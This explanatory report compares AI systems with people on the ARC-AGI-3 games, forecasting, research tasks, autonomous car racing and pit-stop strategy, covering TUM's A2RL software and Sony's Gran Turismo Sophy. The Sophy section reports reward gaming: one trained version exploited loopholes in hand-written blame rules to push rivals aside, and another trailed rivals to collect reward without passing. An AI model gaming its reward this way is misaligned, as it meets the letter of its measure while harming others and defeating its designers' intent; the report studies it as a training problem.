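In September the foundation began to report results from both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface, while the adapted one lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapted setup is probably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. It also gives the model no advice about the games. Such advice can produce high scores that don't carry over to other games. In the foundation's early trials, one hand-built setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

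The standard setup is still a useful test of whether a model can select what to write down. A model that loses 30 points when its memory works differently is less adaptable than a score of 100% suggests. But both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are far above what any model achieved in March.

In its notes, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where the objects were, which click operated which mechanism and the order of the moves it planned. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to remain less efficient than people, solving games only after much more exploration.

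These results weaken the argument that machines need enormous practice at each particular game. GPT-6.2 Astra can plan its way through a game it has never seen, without anyone first collecting a library of matches or running weeks of self-play. How general this ability is remains harder to judge, partly because developers may have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened with the earlier ARC tests. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 correctly used those tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. Specialised preparation can also help a system a great deal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model, running on a single graphics card, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. The model was not trained on the test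 games, but the software around it was built for this sort of puzzle, with files for confirmed rules and for hypotheses the model had ruled out.

Counting only actions also leaves out money and prior experience. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each they finished. The models had also been trained on far more text before the test than any person could read, which Chollet's original definition would count as experience.

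The games are still kind, in that the same action in the same position always has the same effect, and the player has unlimited time and no opponent. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, but the player has to discover an aim the designer has already fixed, rather than choose one. The games therefore test long-range planning combined with choice under uncertainty about the rules.

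Marcus's response to GPT-6 Astra largely fits his earlier view of narrow worlds. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called its success impressive and was pleased that it built symbolic models of the games, an approach he has long advocated. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He called his assessment very tentative.

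### Forecasting and research work

Forecasting lacks the fixed rules and quick feedback of games. A forecaster might have to estimate the chance that a government will fall by August, and can't replay the summer a million times in a simulator. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests on such questions, including the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it until September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

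*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more demanding comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead is equivalent to giving the event that happened a 61% chance rather than 50%, and a 0.26-point lead to giving it 50.1% rather than 50%.

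This is good evidence about one part of choice under uncertainty, the ability to weigh incomplete and conflicting information about the real world. A system whose judgement worked only in games probably couldn't do that well. But a forecasting question is more neatly defined than most decisions, because someone else has chosen it and worded it to have a definite answer by a certain date. The forecaster's estimate also doesn't affect what happens. A rally driver approaching a blind crest needs a good estimate of what lies beyond it too, but must also decide how much risk to accept and set the car's speed, all within a second or two.

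Research work has no answer key. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work as a research group and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same month it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

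The models' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are failures to judge what is worth doing and whether the result is good enough, which is close to choosing an aim. They are also hard to correct by practice, because practice needs a score and somebody has to judge the work to produce one. Newman noticed in early 2025 that the things machines still couldn't do were increasingly in areas that are hard to measure.

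Epoch's test suggests that in late 2026, skilled specialists still did some open-ended work better than models that had outplayed most people at unfamiliar games. It does not show that people in general are better at such work, because one organisation chose the tasks and the standard, and most people would fall short of what a specialist research group expects of its staff. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. How long the specialists' lead will last is uncertain, given that the forecasters' lead fell from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year.

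### Strange intelligence

The same model can thus beat most people at a new game and fail to identify which of its findings matters. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that this should not be surprising. They reject the idea that all minds fit on a single scale, with narrow AI below people and superintelligence above them. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them, so any overall score is partly arbitrary.

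Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar", meaning only that it is familiar to people, and AI "strange". A strange intelligence can combine superhuman insight with errors that hardly any person would make, sometimes within the same activity. KataGo fits this description very well, although their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that normally recognises the object misidentifies it. Marcus and other critics have taken such cases as signs that the program's understanding is superficial. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. They also cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which suggest that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't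 see.

It follows from their account that a bizarre failure at one task does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, so the ring attack is not a good reason to dismiss Go programs. An excellent result at one task also does not show broad ability, so neither a victory at Go nor a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would prove good judgement elsewhere.

The comparison with optical illusions is less reassuring than it sounds. People know about many of their illusions, have built instruments and habits to guard against them, and can usually guess when someone else will be fooled. The comparison also fits almost any mix of successes and failures, so it is little help in predicting where the next failure will come. To find that out, someone needs to test the system in the activity itself, preferably while trying to make it fail, as Wang and colleagues did.

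This is a problem for the delegation claim even where people do have better judgement. A person supervising a machine naturally pays most attention to situations that people find hard. A professional watching KataGo would worry about a complicated fight in the centre of the board, and might not think to check whether it had detected that its own ring of stones was surrounded.

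## Can a computer drive a racing circuit as fast as a professional?

On courses that their teams have mapped and rehearsed, the best driverless cars now lap within about 3% of a professional's time in the same type of car. They have also recorded a few faster times than people, though under conditions that make those wins less impressive than they sound. A racing circuit has more in common with a board game than most roads do, because its corners never move, a team can practise each one hundreds of times, and lap times give a clear score. A car lapping alone also has no opponents to outwit, so it needs only to plan far enough ahead for the fastest possible lap and have the skill to carry out the plan.

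### What a fast lap requires

A racing line is a path that uses the full width of the track to make the corners gentler, so the car can take them faster. The car usually enters a corner from the outside edge, cuts across to the inside and runs wide again at the exit. On a narrow course for student cars, Amaritei and colleagues found that the racing line could cut the lap time by about 9.8%, or two seconds, compared with driving down the middle of the track. The gain could be larger on a full-size circuit, which is wider.

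The driver also needs a speed for every point on the line. Bergerhoff, Baader and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Performance Limits in Autonomous Racing*, use a common way to calculate it:

1. For each point, work out the highest speed at which the tyres can hold the curve.
2. Go forwards along the line and lower any speed that the car could not reach by accelerating from the point before.
3. Go backwards along the line and lower any speed from which the car could not brake in time for the next point.

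The backward step uses the formula

earlier speed = √(later speed² + 2 × braking × distance)

Suppose a car has to enter a corner at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and can brake at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. A hundred metres before the corner, it can be travelling at up to √(900 + 4,000) = 70 metres per second, or 252 km/h. If it is going any faster, it can't slow down enough for the corner, and if it is going slower, it loses time.

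Braking and turning use the same tyre grip. In Bergerhoff and colleagues' model, a car using 60% of its cornering limit can still brake at 80% of its braking limit, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A skilled driver therefore eases off the brakes gradually while turning into a corner, and control at the handling limit means doing this precisely, lap after lap.

### The Munich car, from sensors to steering

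In April 2024 a team from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the first Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League, or A2RL. The organisers supply the cars, which are modified versions of the single-seaters used in Japan's Super Formula series, so the teams compete mainly on software. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning software worked.

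The software must first locate the car. A satellite receiver works well in the open, but the signal fails on several parts of Abu Dhabi's Yas Marina Circuit. The team therefore mapped the track in three dimensions beforehand, using lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. During a run, the software shifts each new lidar or radar scan until it lines up with the map, which gives the car's position. It then combines this estimate with the satellite position, wheel speeds and other motion measurements, giving the satellite and map positions less weight when they are less certain. Matching scans to the map was about as accurate as a good satellite fix.

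Such accuracy is hard to achieve at speed. *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (Betz, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, cites tests of an earlier driverless racing car whose average error along the track was 1.9 metres at 100 km/h and 4.92 metres at 200 km/h. A five-metre error in the wrong direction makes a car brake five metres late.

Before the race, a computer calculates the fastest line around the whole circuit. During the race, planning software repeatedly generates many possible paths for the next four seconds, which cover about 280 metres at top speed. It throws out paths that turn too sharply, leave the track, break a speed limit from race control or clearly need more acceleration than the car can produce. It then scores the remaining paths and picks the one with the lowest score. A path's score rises if it strays from the racing line or the planned speed, or if it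 comes too close to another car, though this last part isn't needed when the car is alone on the track.

A tracking controller then works out the accelerations needed to keep the car on the chosen path, and simpler controllers turn these into steering, throttle and brake commands. On the team's fastest lap in prequalifying, the car reached about 250 km/h and accelerations of about 20 m/s², and stayed within a metre of its planned path except at one corner.

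Some of the speed came from a more accurate model of the car's limits. The team's earlier controller represented the trade-off between braking and turning as a diamond, which leaves a car at 60% of its cornering limit with only 40% of its braking. The new version used an octagon, which is much closer to the real curve. At the same level of cornering, a regular octagon drawn inside a circle would leave about 75% of the braking. Hoffmann and colleagues say the change improved their lap time significantly.

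The team also found that the car repeated some of its errors on every lap. If it always ran wide at a certain corner, they moved the edge of the track in the calculation so that the planned line allowed for the error.

### A map of grip

All these calculations depend on how much grip the tyres have, and grip varies around a circuit. Rubber builds up on the racing line and debris collects away from it. Hoffmann and colleagues cite measurements on several tracks in which variations of 50% were common. Their software divides the track into a grid and stores a multiplier, θ, in each cell:

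permitted acceleration = θ × baseline acceleration

The baseline comes from a model of the car and depends on its speed and the slope of the track.

In the earlier braking example, the car needed 100 metres to slow from 70 to 30 metres per second at the baseline braking of 20 m/s². If the cells before the corner hold a multiplier of 0.8, the permitted braking falls to 16 m/s². The car now needs (4,900 − 900) / (2 × 16) = 125 metres, so it has to brake 25 metres earlier. If the software did not account for the lower grip, the car would brake at the old point and reach the corner at about 41 metres per second instead of 30.

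The map gives lower values to areas away from the racing line, where the team had less data and expected more dirt. The car therefore drives more cautiously when it leaves the line to overtake.

The grip map also reflects the software's limits. Where the controller struggled with a corner, the team lowered the multiplier, even if the tyres could have taken more, and raised it again as the controller improved. The map therefore records how hard this software can push this car at each point, which is close to what a racing driver learns in practice.

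In this case, engineers did much of the learning by refining the map after test runs. Hoffmann and colleagues call this effort significant and would like future cars to build the map while driving. *GripMap* (Werner, Schwehn and colleagues, 2025), the original study of the method, found that consulting the map added only 0.77% to the software's running time. But the map does not change during a run, so one made on a dry track would be badly wrong after a shower. The Munich team accounted for changes in tyre temperature separately. Each session started on cold tyres, and nobody was allowed to intervene during official runs. The team had measured how grip changed as the tyres warmed up and built this into the planning, which let the car go faster than its rivals on cool tyres.

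### Gran Turismo Sophy and racing drones

Sony AI developed Gran Turismo Sophy for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, and Peter Wurman and colleagues described it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022). Sophy learned to drive fast without a hand-built planner or controller. Its neural network receives the car's speed and other measurements, the shape of the track ahead and the positions of nearby cars. It outputs a steering command and a throttle or brake command ten times a second.

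The network started with no driving skill. Training rewarded it for progress along the track and penalised it for leaving the course, hitting a wall or colliding with another car. Within a day or two it was faster than about 95% of the people in the researchers' comparison data. Cutting the last few tenths of a second from its lap time took more than a week longer and brought the total to about 45,000 hours of driving, or about five years without a break.

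Sony AI tested Sophy against some of the world's best Gran Turismo players in July 2021. Sophy won the solo time trials but lost the team match 70–86. In that match, four Sophy cars raced four people over three races, with double points for the last one. In a rematch that October, Sophy won 104–52. Between the two matches, the researchers had

- enlarged the network;
- improved the training procedure;
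- adjusted some of its inputs and rewards;
- given it a better mix of opponents to practise against.

They changed all this at once, so we can't tell from the scores which change mattered most. But Sophy was already faster than the players over a single lap in July, so it probably didn't lose for lack of speed, and it had more to learn about racing around other cars.

Sophy and the Munich software divide the work between people and machines differently. The Munich engineers had two months with a real car, and every crash cost them money and lost them track time, so they built as much knowledge as they could into the software. Sophy could crash repeatedly in the game without those losses. The game also gave it exact positions, whereas much of the Munich software works out where the car is and what is around it.

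Drone racing shows that skill learned in a simulator can transfer to a real machine. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), trained a system called Swift mainly in simulation, then used data from real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Swift flew a small drone through a course of seven gates using only the drone's camera and motion sensors, while its human opponents steered by live video from their drones. It won 15 of 25 races against three champions and set the fastest time. The pilots had a week to practise on the course, so both sides knew it well. Unlike a car, however, a drone has no tyres, and the indoor course had no wind or rain.

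### Lap times against people

Full-size cars took longer to approach human pace. The best-known early one was Shelley, an Audi TTS that Stanford University converted to drive itself. In 2010 Shelley climbed Pikes Peak, a mountain road in Colorado, in 27 minutes, about ten minutes longer than an expert would have needed. It later lapped Thunderhill Raceway in California at over 190 km/h. Stanford reported in 2019 that its lap times were comparable to a skilled amateur's.

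In the Abu Dhabi league, driverless cars can be compared with a professional driving the same type of car. In 2024 the fastest driverless cars were about 10 seconds a lap slower than Daniil Kvyat, who finished on the podium three times in Formula 1. By November 2025 the gap had shrunk to 1.58 seconds, with best laps of 57.57 seconds for Kvyat and 59.15 for the Munich car, according to RACER's *Year 2 for the A2RL brings the wow factor to autonomous racing* (2025).

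The improvement is real, but the gap in seconds overstates it because the 2025 lap was shorter. The Munich car's best prequalifying time in 2024 was 118.985 seconds, and a lap of the 2025 layout takes about half as long. The gap fell to about a sixth of its earlier size in seconds, but only to about a third as a share of Kvyat's time, from roughly 9% to 2.7%.

Kvyat did not overtake the driverless car, which can give the wrong impression of who was faster. The driverless car started 10 seconds ahead. If Kvyat had gained 1.58 seconds a lap, he would have caught it in the seventh of the ten laps, but the two finished nose to tail. Perhaps the driverless car was more consistent, so Kvyat's usual advantage was smaller than the best laps suggest. But both sides raced under "non-interference rules for safety" (Aletihad, 2026), which may have discouraged him from passing. A2RL says it aimed to compare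 the fastest laps and that the finishing order was not the test.

Driverless cars have recorded better times than people in two cases. At Modena in Italy in 2025, a car running software from Unimore Racing, a university team from Modena and Reggio Emilia, lapped in 58.3 seconds. A person driving a Lamborghini Huracán STO had set the previous record of 59.3 seconds. Robotics and Automation News (2025) called this the first time that an autonomous vehicle had broken a human driver's track record. But Unimore's car was a purpose-built single-seater and the Lamborghini was a sports car, so the times are poor evidence of which driver was better.

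Unimore's other success was in Abu Dhabi that October, when the team lapped in 58.87 seconds against a professional's 59.20 (Awan, 2025, *Autonomous racer beats human driver benchmark lap at A2RL Season 2 qualification*). However, the professional had set that time on laps meant for collecting data, and may not have been trying to go as fast as possible. A month later Kvyat beat Unimore's time by 1.3 seconds.

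| Circuit | Driverless car compared with the person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Yas Marina, 2024 | about 10 s slower | same type of car, longer layout |
| Modena, 2025 | 1.0 s faster | different cars |
| Yas Marina, October 2025 | 0.33 s faster | person on data-collection laps |
| Yas Marina, November 2025 | 1.58 s slower | same type of car, Kvyat's best lap |
| Imola, 2026 | 0.85 s slower | a professional's benchmark lap |

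The Imola result comes from the league's first race outside Abu Dhabi, on 5 September 2026. NTU Singapore's *Singapore team wins world's first multi-car autonomous race in Europe* (2026) reports a gap of 0.85 seconds to the benchmark set by Juju Noda, a Super Formula driver, which is less than 1% of a lap of just over a minute and a half. This would be the closest result so far if Noda was driving flat out, and the Abu Dhabi benchmark shows why that condition matters. The fastest driverless lap also came in testing. In qualifying, Unimore took pole position with 1 minute 37.314 seconds, and the fastest race lap was about 1 minute 40, according to Professional Motorsport World.

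Team Kinetiz won at Imola despite qualifying nearly three seconds slower than Unimore, which had the quickest car. Unimore was leading when a technical fault slowed its car, and the car behind ran into it.

Two days earlier, a separate competition, the Indy Autonomous Challenge, held a race at Laguna Seca in California. Purdue University's *Purdue AI Racing team sets track record at Laguna Seca* reports a lap of 1 minute 27.731 seconds, the first under 1:28 by a driverless car there. The best driverless lap of 2025 was 1:29.790, according to Purdue University's *Purdue AI Racing gears up for toughest challenge yet* (2026). The two-second gain in a year shows that the software is still improving quickly, but we can't tell how close it is to human pace without a professional's time in the same car.

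A driverless car from the Chinese company Xiaomi set another driverless record at the Nürburgring in Germany in June 2026. The car was evidently not at a professional's level, since Carscoops' *Think You Could Beat This Driverless Xiaomi Around The Ring?* (2026) told readers who thought they could beat it that they might be right. The lap may not matter much as sport, and Kalmowitz (2026), in *I Am Unmoved By The Autonomous Nürburgring Lap Record*, asked why such a lap mattered or whom it would inspire.

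In November, three South Korean student teams raced at the Everland Speedway, south of Seoul. Their software was "end-to-end", meaning one learned system turns sensor data into driving commands, which makes it more like Sophy than the Munich car's software. 안 (2026) reports in *가상 트랙서 실력은 검증"…대학생 E2E 자율주행 AI, 실제 포뮬러로 서킷 달렸다* that the teams had qualified in a simulator in May and then moved their programs to real electric formula cars, which ran alone and then three at a time. The Abu Dhabi league's 2026 season is due to finish at Yas Marina.

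Driverless cars, then, have nearly matched a professional's execution on courses that their teams have mapped and rehearsed. The teams had nine days of testing at Imola, and Purdue's students spent three weeks practising at Laguna Seca after dozens of hours in simulation. According to TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi*, the Munich team had 19 members in Abu Dhabi in 2025 and several test days before the race. Professionals also practise and have engineers, so this preparation does not make the comparison unfair, but the lap times reflect the engineers' work as well as the software's ability to cope with a track.

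### Student cars, reaction times and an unfamiliar course

Formula Student, an engineering competition for universities, has separate events for human-driven and driverless cars. In the skidpad event, the car drives around two circles with a radius of 10.75 metres, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. This needs hardly any planning and mostly tests how close the car can stay to its cornering limit. Amaritei and colleagues compared the average times of the top three cars in each category at the German event. The driverless cars took 70% longer than the human-driven ones in 2019 but only 6.6% longer in 2025, while the human-driven times hardly changed.

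Cornering acceleration on a circle rises with the square of the speed, so the early gap was larger in acceleration than in speed. In 2019 the driverless cars cornered at about 35% of the human-driven cars' acceleration, and in 2025 at about 88%. Part of the remaining difference may come from the cars, since the two groups did not have to use the same ones.

Fast reactions might seem to give computers an obvious advantage. Amaritei and colleagues measured the delay between sensing and action in their own university's driverless student car at 277 milliseconds. They compare this with several figures for people:

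- 600 to 700 milliseconds is typical when driving a car.
- About 330 milliseconds is the average for elite racing drivers pressing a button when they see a signal, against 370 for other people.
- 200 milliseconds is the lowest figure for a racing driver, and it is anecdotal.

At 70 metres per second, a car covers about 19 metres in 277 milliseconds and 23 metres in 330, and those four metres could decide whether it hits an obstacle. But the software ran on a car with a top speed of about 30 km/h, and it only had to find a path between cones. Pressing a button is also much simpler than controlling a skid, and an experienced driver often prepares a response before anything happens. Amaritei and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how quickly a racing driver corrects an expectation about what comes next, which would be the useful measurement. They also see the skidpad times as evidence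 that computers have closed the gap in reactions, but this evidence is weak because nothing unexpected happens on a skidpad.

Bergerhoff and colleagues compared a driverless student car with a human driver on a course new to both. The car's software builds a grip map while driving. It scores the car's stability at each point on the track, using signs such as sliding tyres or drifting off the planned path. A score of 1 means the car was exactly at its limit. The software lowers the map's multiplier for that point on the next lap if the score was above 1, and raises it if the score was, for example, 0.8. With a correction strength of 0.5 and no other adjustments, that score would raise a multiplier of 0.70 to 0.80.

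The new software applies its correction separately at each point on the track. Some earlier systems used a single multiplier for the whole lap, so one slippery patch slowed the car everywhere. Over ten laps, the new software averaged 26.90 seconds a lap, compared with 29.30 for a version with a fixed, cautious multiplier.

The human driver had never driven the car or seen the track, which had three types of asphalt. On the first lap, the driver misjudged the grip and skidded, and the human and the computer finished with similar times.

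The driver then improved much faster than the software, reaching a best time by about the third lap. On the tenth lap, the software was still improving and still about three seconds slower than the driver. Its speeds on the eighth lap followed almost the same pattern as the driver's on the second.

The racing line may explain much of the final gap, because the driverless car stayed in the middle of the track while the driver could use its full width. On Amaritei and colleagues' course, the choice of line alone made a difference of two seconds a lap. The line does not explain as easily why the driver needed only three laps to learn what the software was still learning after ten. Bergerhoff and colleagues attribute this to experience, which lets a driver guess the grip of a new surface and recover from a wrong guess. A driver who can catch a skid can find the limit by going slightly past it,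 whereas their software approaches it gradually.

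## Can a computer decide when to overtake, pit and take risks?

A car that laps quickly on an empty track can still lose a race by getting stuck behind a slower car or stopping for tyres at the wrong time. Overtaking is part of racecraft, which concerns the next few corners and one or two nearby rivals. Pit stops are part of race strategy, which requires planning over the whole race. Both require decisions under uncertainty. How much risk to take depends partly on what the team wants from the race.

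Amaritei and colleagues see driverless cars as fast but weak at racecraft, strategy and safety. Results from real circuits support this view of racecraft. Their claim about strategy is weaker, because programs already choose pit stops well in simulated races, but people still make those decisions in real ones.

### How the Munich car planned an overtake

The Munich car that won the 2024 Abu Dhabi final based each overtaking decision on a prediction of where its rival would go. Its sensors could track other cars up to 200 metres away. For each one, the software predicted a single path, assuming that every team wants the fastest lap. If a rival was 40% of the way from the racing line to the edge of the track, the software predicted that it would stay at 40% through the coming corners. It also predicted that a rival driving slightly slower than expected would keep doing so.

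These assumptions fail when cars fight for position, so the engineers added the league's right-of-way rules. An overtake starts when the car behind is close enough and far enough to one side. Until then, the leading car may follow its own line. After that, it must leave any space that was already there, but it doesn't have to open a gap. The software therefore predicted that a car being overtaken would keep a constant distance from the edge of the track. It ignored cars behind unless they were close and well to one side.

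The planner then picked the path with the lowest score. Besides the terms for the racing line and speed, Hoffmann and colleagues included penalties for the risk of a collision, closeness to a rival's predicted position and small demands beyond the grip limit, which may be worth accepting to avoid a crash. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off:

| Path | Off the racing line | Too slow | Close to rival | Beyond grip limit | Total |
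|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Pass on the inside | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The car passes. If the engineers had doubled the penalty for being close to a rival, the totals would be 8 and 9, and the car would stay behind.

This method failed in an earlier event that week, in which pairs of cars took turns to attack and defend. The Munich software predicted that the car ahead would head for the inside of a corner, and planned to follow it through. That car braked earlier than predicted, and the two collided.

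Technical problems in the time trial left the Munich car starting the four-car final in third place, with seven laps to pass two rivals. Before the race, the team simulated many overtakes to find settings that would avoid another crash. In the final, the car used its advantage on cold tyres to catch the leaders, then took the winning position on the inside of turn 5.

The software chose when and where to make that pass. But the engineers had already set the racing line, the grip map, the tyre-temperature model, the right-of-way thresholds and the weights in the score, so they had in effect decided how bold the car would be. Race control could also forbid overtaking. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that every rival in their simulations ran Munich's own software, so the tests could easily have missed how other teams' cars behave.

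### When each driver's choice depends on the other's

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from the collision that a single predicted path is not enough. A rival may or may not give way, and its choice could depend on the path the planner takes. A game-theoretic planner accounts for this. One kind works out the rival's best response to each of its own options, then picks the option with the best result after that response. Another adjusts both cars' plans in turn until neither car could do better by changing only its own plan. This is an equilibrium, as in poker.

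Suppose that gaining a place is worth 1 point, losing one costs 1 and a collision costs each driver 5. A driver is thinking of diving down the inside of a corner, and believes that the car ahead will leave room with probability q. If it doesn't, they collide. The dive is worth

q − 5(1 − q)

on average, which is positive only if q is more than 5/6. Once the attacker is alongside, the defender should leave room, because losing one point is better than losing five. An attacker who knows this will try to get alongside early. On the other hand, a defender with a reputation for never giving way may not face an attack at all. In two-player poker, one side's loss is the other's gain, but a collision hurts both drivers, so a threat to risk one can be effective.

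This is why a person could exploit a car that always keeps its distance. Amaritei and colleagues point out that when a human driver approaches in the Abu Dhabi league, the driverless car keeps a safe gap. The person can take the line they want into a corner, knowing that the car will yield. In the example, q is 1, so attacking is always worthwhile. Organisers have so far kept people and driverless cars apart with staggered starts and speed caps, so this weakness is a sensible prediction that no driver has yet demonstrated in open racing.

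Driverless cars are becoming less cautious around each other. In the league's first season, some stopped on the track when they got close to another car, and others queued behind them. Amaritei and colleagues report high-risk overtakes in the second. Leiphone's *慕尼黑工大Johannes Betz 教授：时速300公里的自动驾驶超车* covers a June 2026 talk in which Johannes Betz, one of the Munich team's leaders, described game theory as a key part of its planning. Betz showed the team's car deciding when to pass and running side by side with a rival. He said the move works nine times in ten and would probably end in a crash the tenth time.

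With the invented points above, a 90% chance of success makes the move worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the car should try it. If a collision lost the car 10 points instead of 5, the value would fall to −0.1, and the car should wait. Better prediction can improve the 90% estimate, but someone still has to decide how many points a crash should lose. Amaritei and colleagues note that a driverless car cannot be hurt, so it could take risks that a person would refuse. To make the contest fairer, they suggest training these cars with larger penalties for more violent crashes.

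### How Sophy learned to pass and avoid blame

Gran Turismo Sophy learned to race from rewards, but Wurman and colleagues explain that rewarding progress around the track was not enough. The program could collect plenty of reward by following a fast rival and never risking a pass. They therefore added a reward for each metre gained on a nearby car and an equal penalty for each metre lost.

Sophy needed special practice at drafting. A car close behind another meets less air resistance, and its driver can use the extra speed to pull out and pass on a straight. The chance to do this may come only a few times in a race, or never. If the opponent always drives on the right, the program will learn to pass only on the left. A retired Gran Turismo competitor helped the researchers identify situations that were likely to decide races, and Sophy practised variations of them throughout its training.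 In the drafting exercises, simple programs steered the opponents along lines the researchers had chosen. Sophy also learned to block, to disrupt a follower's draft and to pass in corners. In one corner of the July 2021 match, two Sophy cars passed two human drivers who were both trying to protect the inside.

Self-play alone would not have prepared Sophy to race people. If a person braked a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would have, Sophy would hit the car from behind and receive a penalty. The Munich car made much the same mistake on a real track. Sony's researchers dealt with the problem by training Sophy against both its earlier versions and the game's slower built-in drivers.

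Avoiding blame was harder to teach, because racing's rules on contact are vague and human stewards judge each incident in context. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to turn their judgement into numbers:

| Penalty in training | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Any contact, whoever caused it | Sometimes braked or gave way too readily |
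| A very large penalty for any contact | Pulled over, let everyone pass and drove on alone |
| Only contact that hand-written rules blamed on Sophy | Found loopholes and pushed rivals aside |
| A small penalty for any contact and more for clear offences | Raced closely with few offences |

Just over a week before the July match, testers warned that stewards would disqualify the version that pushed rivals aside. The researchers then switched to the combined penalty. Part of it grew with the square of the closing speed, so it was nine times as large for running into the back of a car at 6 metres per second as at 2. In the match, the Sophy cars received two collision penalties and a warning, against one penalty for the human team. Sophy was no longer a danger to rivals, but there were too few incidents to show which side drove more fairly.

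The choice of training opponents also affected how it drove in traffic. Versions trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions, while versions trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and became uncompetitive.

Sophy remained weak at planning further ahead. According to Wurman and colleagues, the 2021 version took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left the rival enough road to draft past again. It also tried hard to pass opponents who were about to serve a penalty, instead of waiting for them to slow down.

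### When is a pit stop worth the time?

Suppose driving through the pit lane and changing tyres takes 30 seconds, while driving past the pits on the track takes 8. A stop then takes 22 seconds longer than staying out. If fresh tyres are 1.3 seconds a lap faster and 15 laps remain, they gain 19.5 seconds, so stopping loses 2.5 seconds overall.

An accident can reverse the decision about whether to pit. Officials may send out a safety car, which leads the field slowly while marshals clear the track. In *Virtual Strategy Engineer*, Heilmeier, Thomaser and colleagues (2020) put lap times behind a safety car at about 160% of normal. At that pace, driving past the pits takes 12.8 seconds, but the pit lane still takes 30 because its speed limit has not changed. The time lost by stopping therefore falls to 17.2 seconds. If 15 laps of racing remain after the safety car leaves, stopping gains 2.3 seconds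 overall.

For a car alone on the track, a computer can work out the best plan exactly. Heilmeier and colleagues use a simple model in which a tyre that is *a* laps old costs k₀ + k₁*a* seconds a lap. A soft tyre has a low k₀ and a high k₁, meaning that it starts fast and wears quickly. Over a stint of *n* laps, the total loss is

k₀*n* + k₁*n*(*n* + 1)/2

The wear term grows roughly with the square of the stint's length, so several short stints lose less time to wear than one long one. With k₁ = 0.1, a 50-lap stint loses 127.5 seconds to wear, while two 25-lap stints lose a total of 65 seconds. Splitting the stint therefore saves 62.5 seconds of wear, well over the 22 seconds lost to a stop.

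In Heilmeier and colleagues' example of a 55-lap race, the best plan was 22 laps on soft tyres and 33 on medium. It beat the best two-stop plan by only 3.3 seconds over nearly an hour and a half of racing. The computer compared all 22 permitted combinations of tyres in about 0.15 seconds.

Rivals make the problem much harder. In an "undercut", a driver stuck behind another stops first and uses the fresh tyres to gain time. If the driver was 1 second behind and gains 2 seconds before the rival stops, they come out ahead without passing on the track. The rival may see this coming and stop first, so the best lap to stop depends on what each driver expects the other to do. Méndez and Thraves (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision Support for Formula 1 Pit-Stop Strategy*, cite a game-theoretic model that has billions of possible situations with just two drivers.

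### Programs that choose pit stops

Heilmeier and colleagues built their "virtual strategy engineer" from two neural networks. On each lap, one decides whether to stop and, if so, the other chooses the tyres. The researchers trained the networks on Formula One races between 2014 and 2019. For pit-stop decisions, they used only data from drivers who finished in the top ten, assuming that these drivers' teams had usually chosen well.

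The researchers then simulated the 2019 Austrian Grand Prix 10,000 times for each way of choosing Lewis Hamilton's strategy, while the other drivers kept their real strategies. Hamilton's average finishing position was 3.4 with his real strategy, 3.1 with a fixed plan calculated in advance and 2.9 with the virtual engineer. When random safety cars were added, he averaged 2.7 with the virtual engineer, while the fixed plan lost most of its advantage. In the races without safety cars, the virtual engineer made almost no difference to another driver, Valtteri Bottas. The virtual engineer was good at responding to events, but it had learned by imitating teams and could pick up their mistakes. It also did not learn to actively use undercuts.

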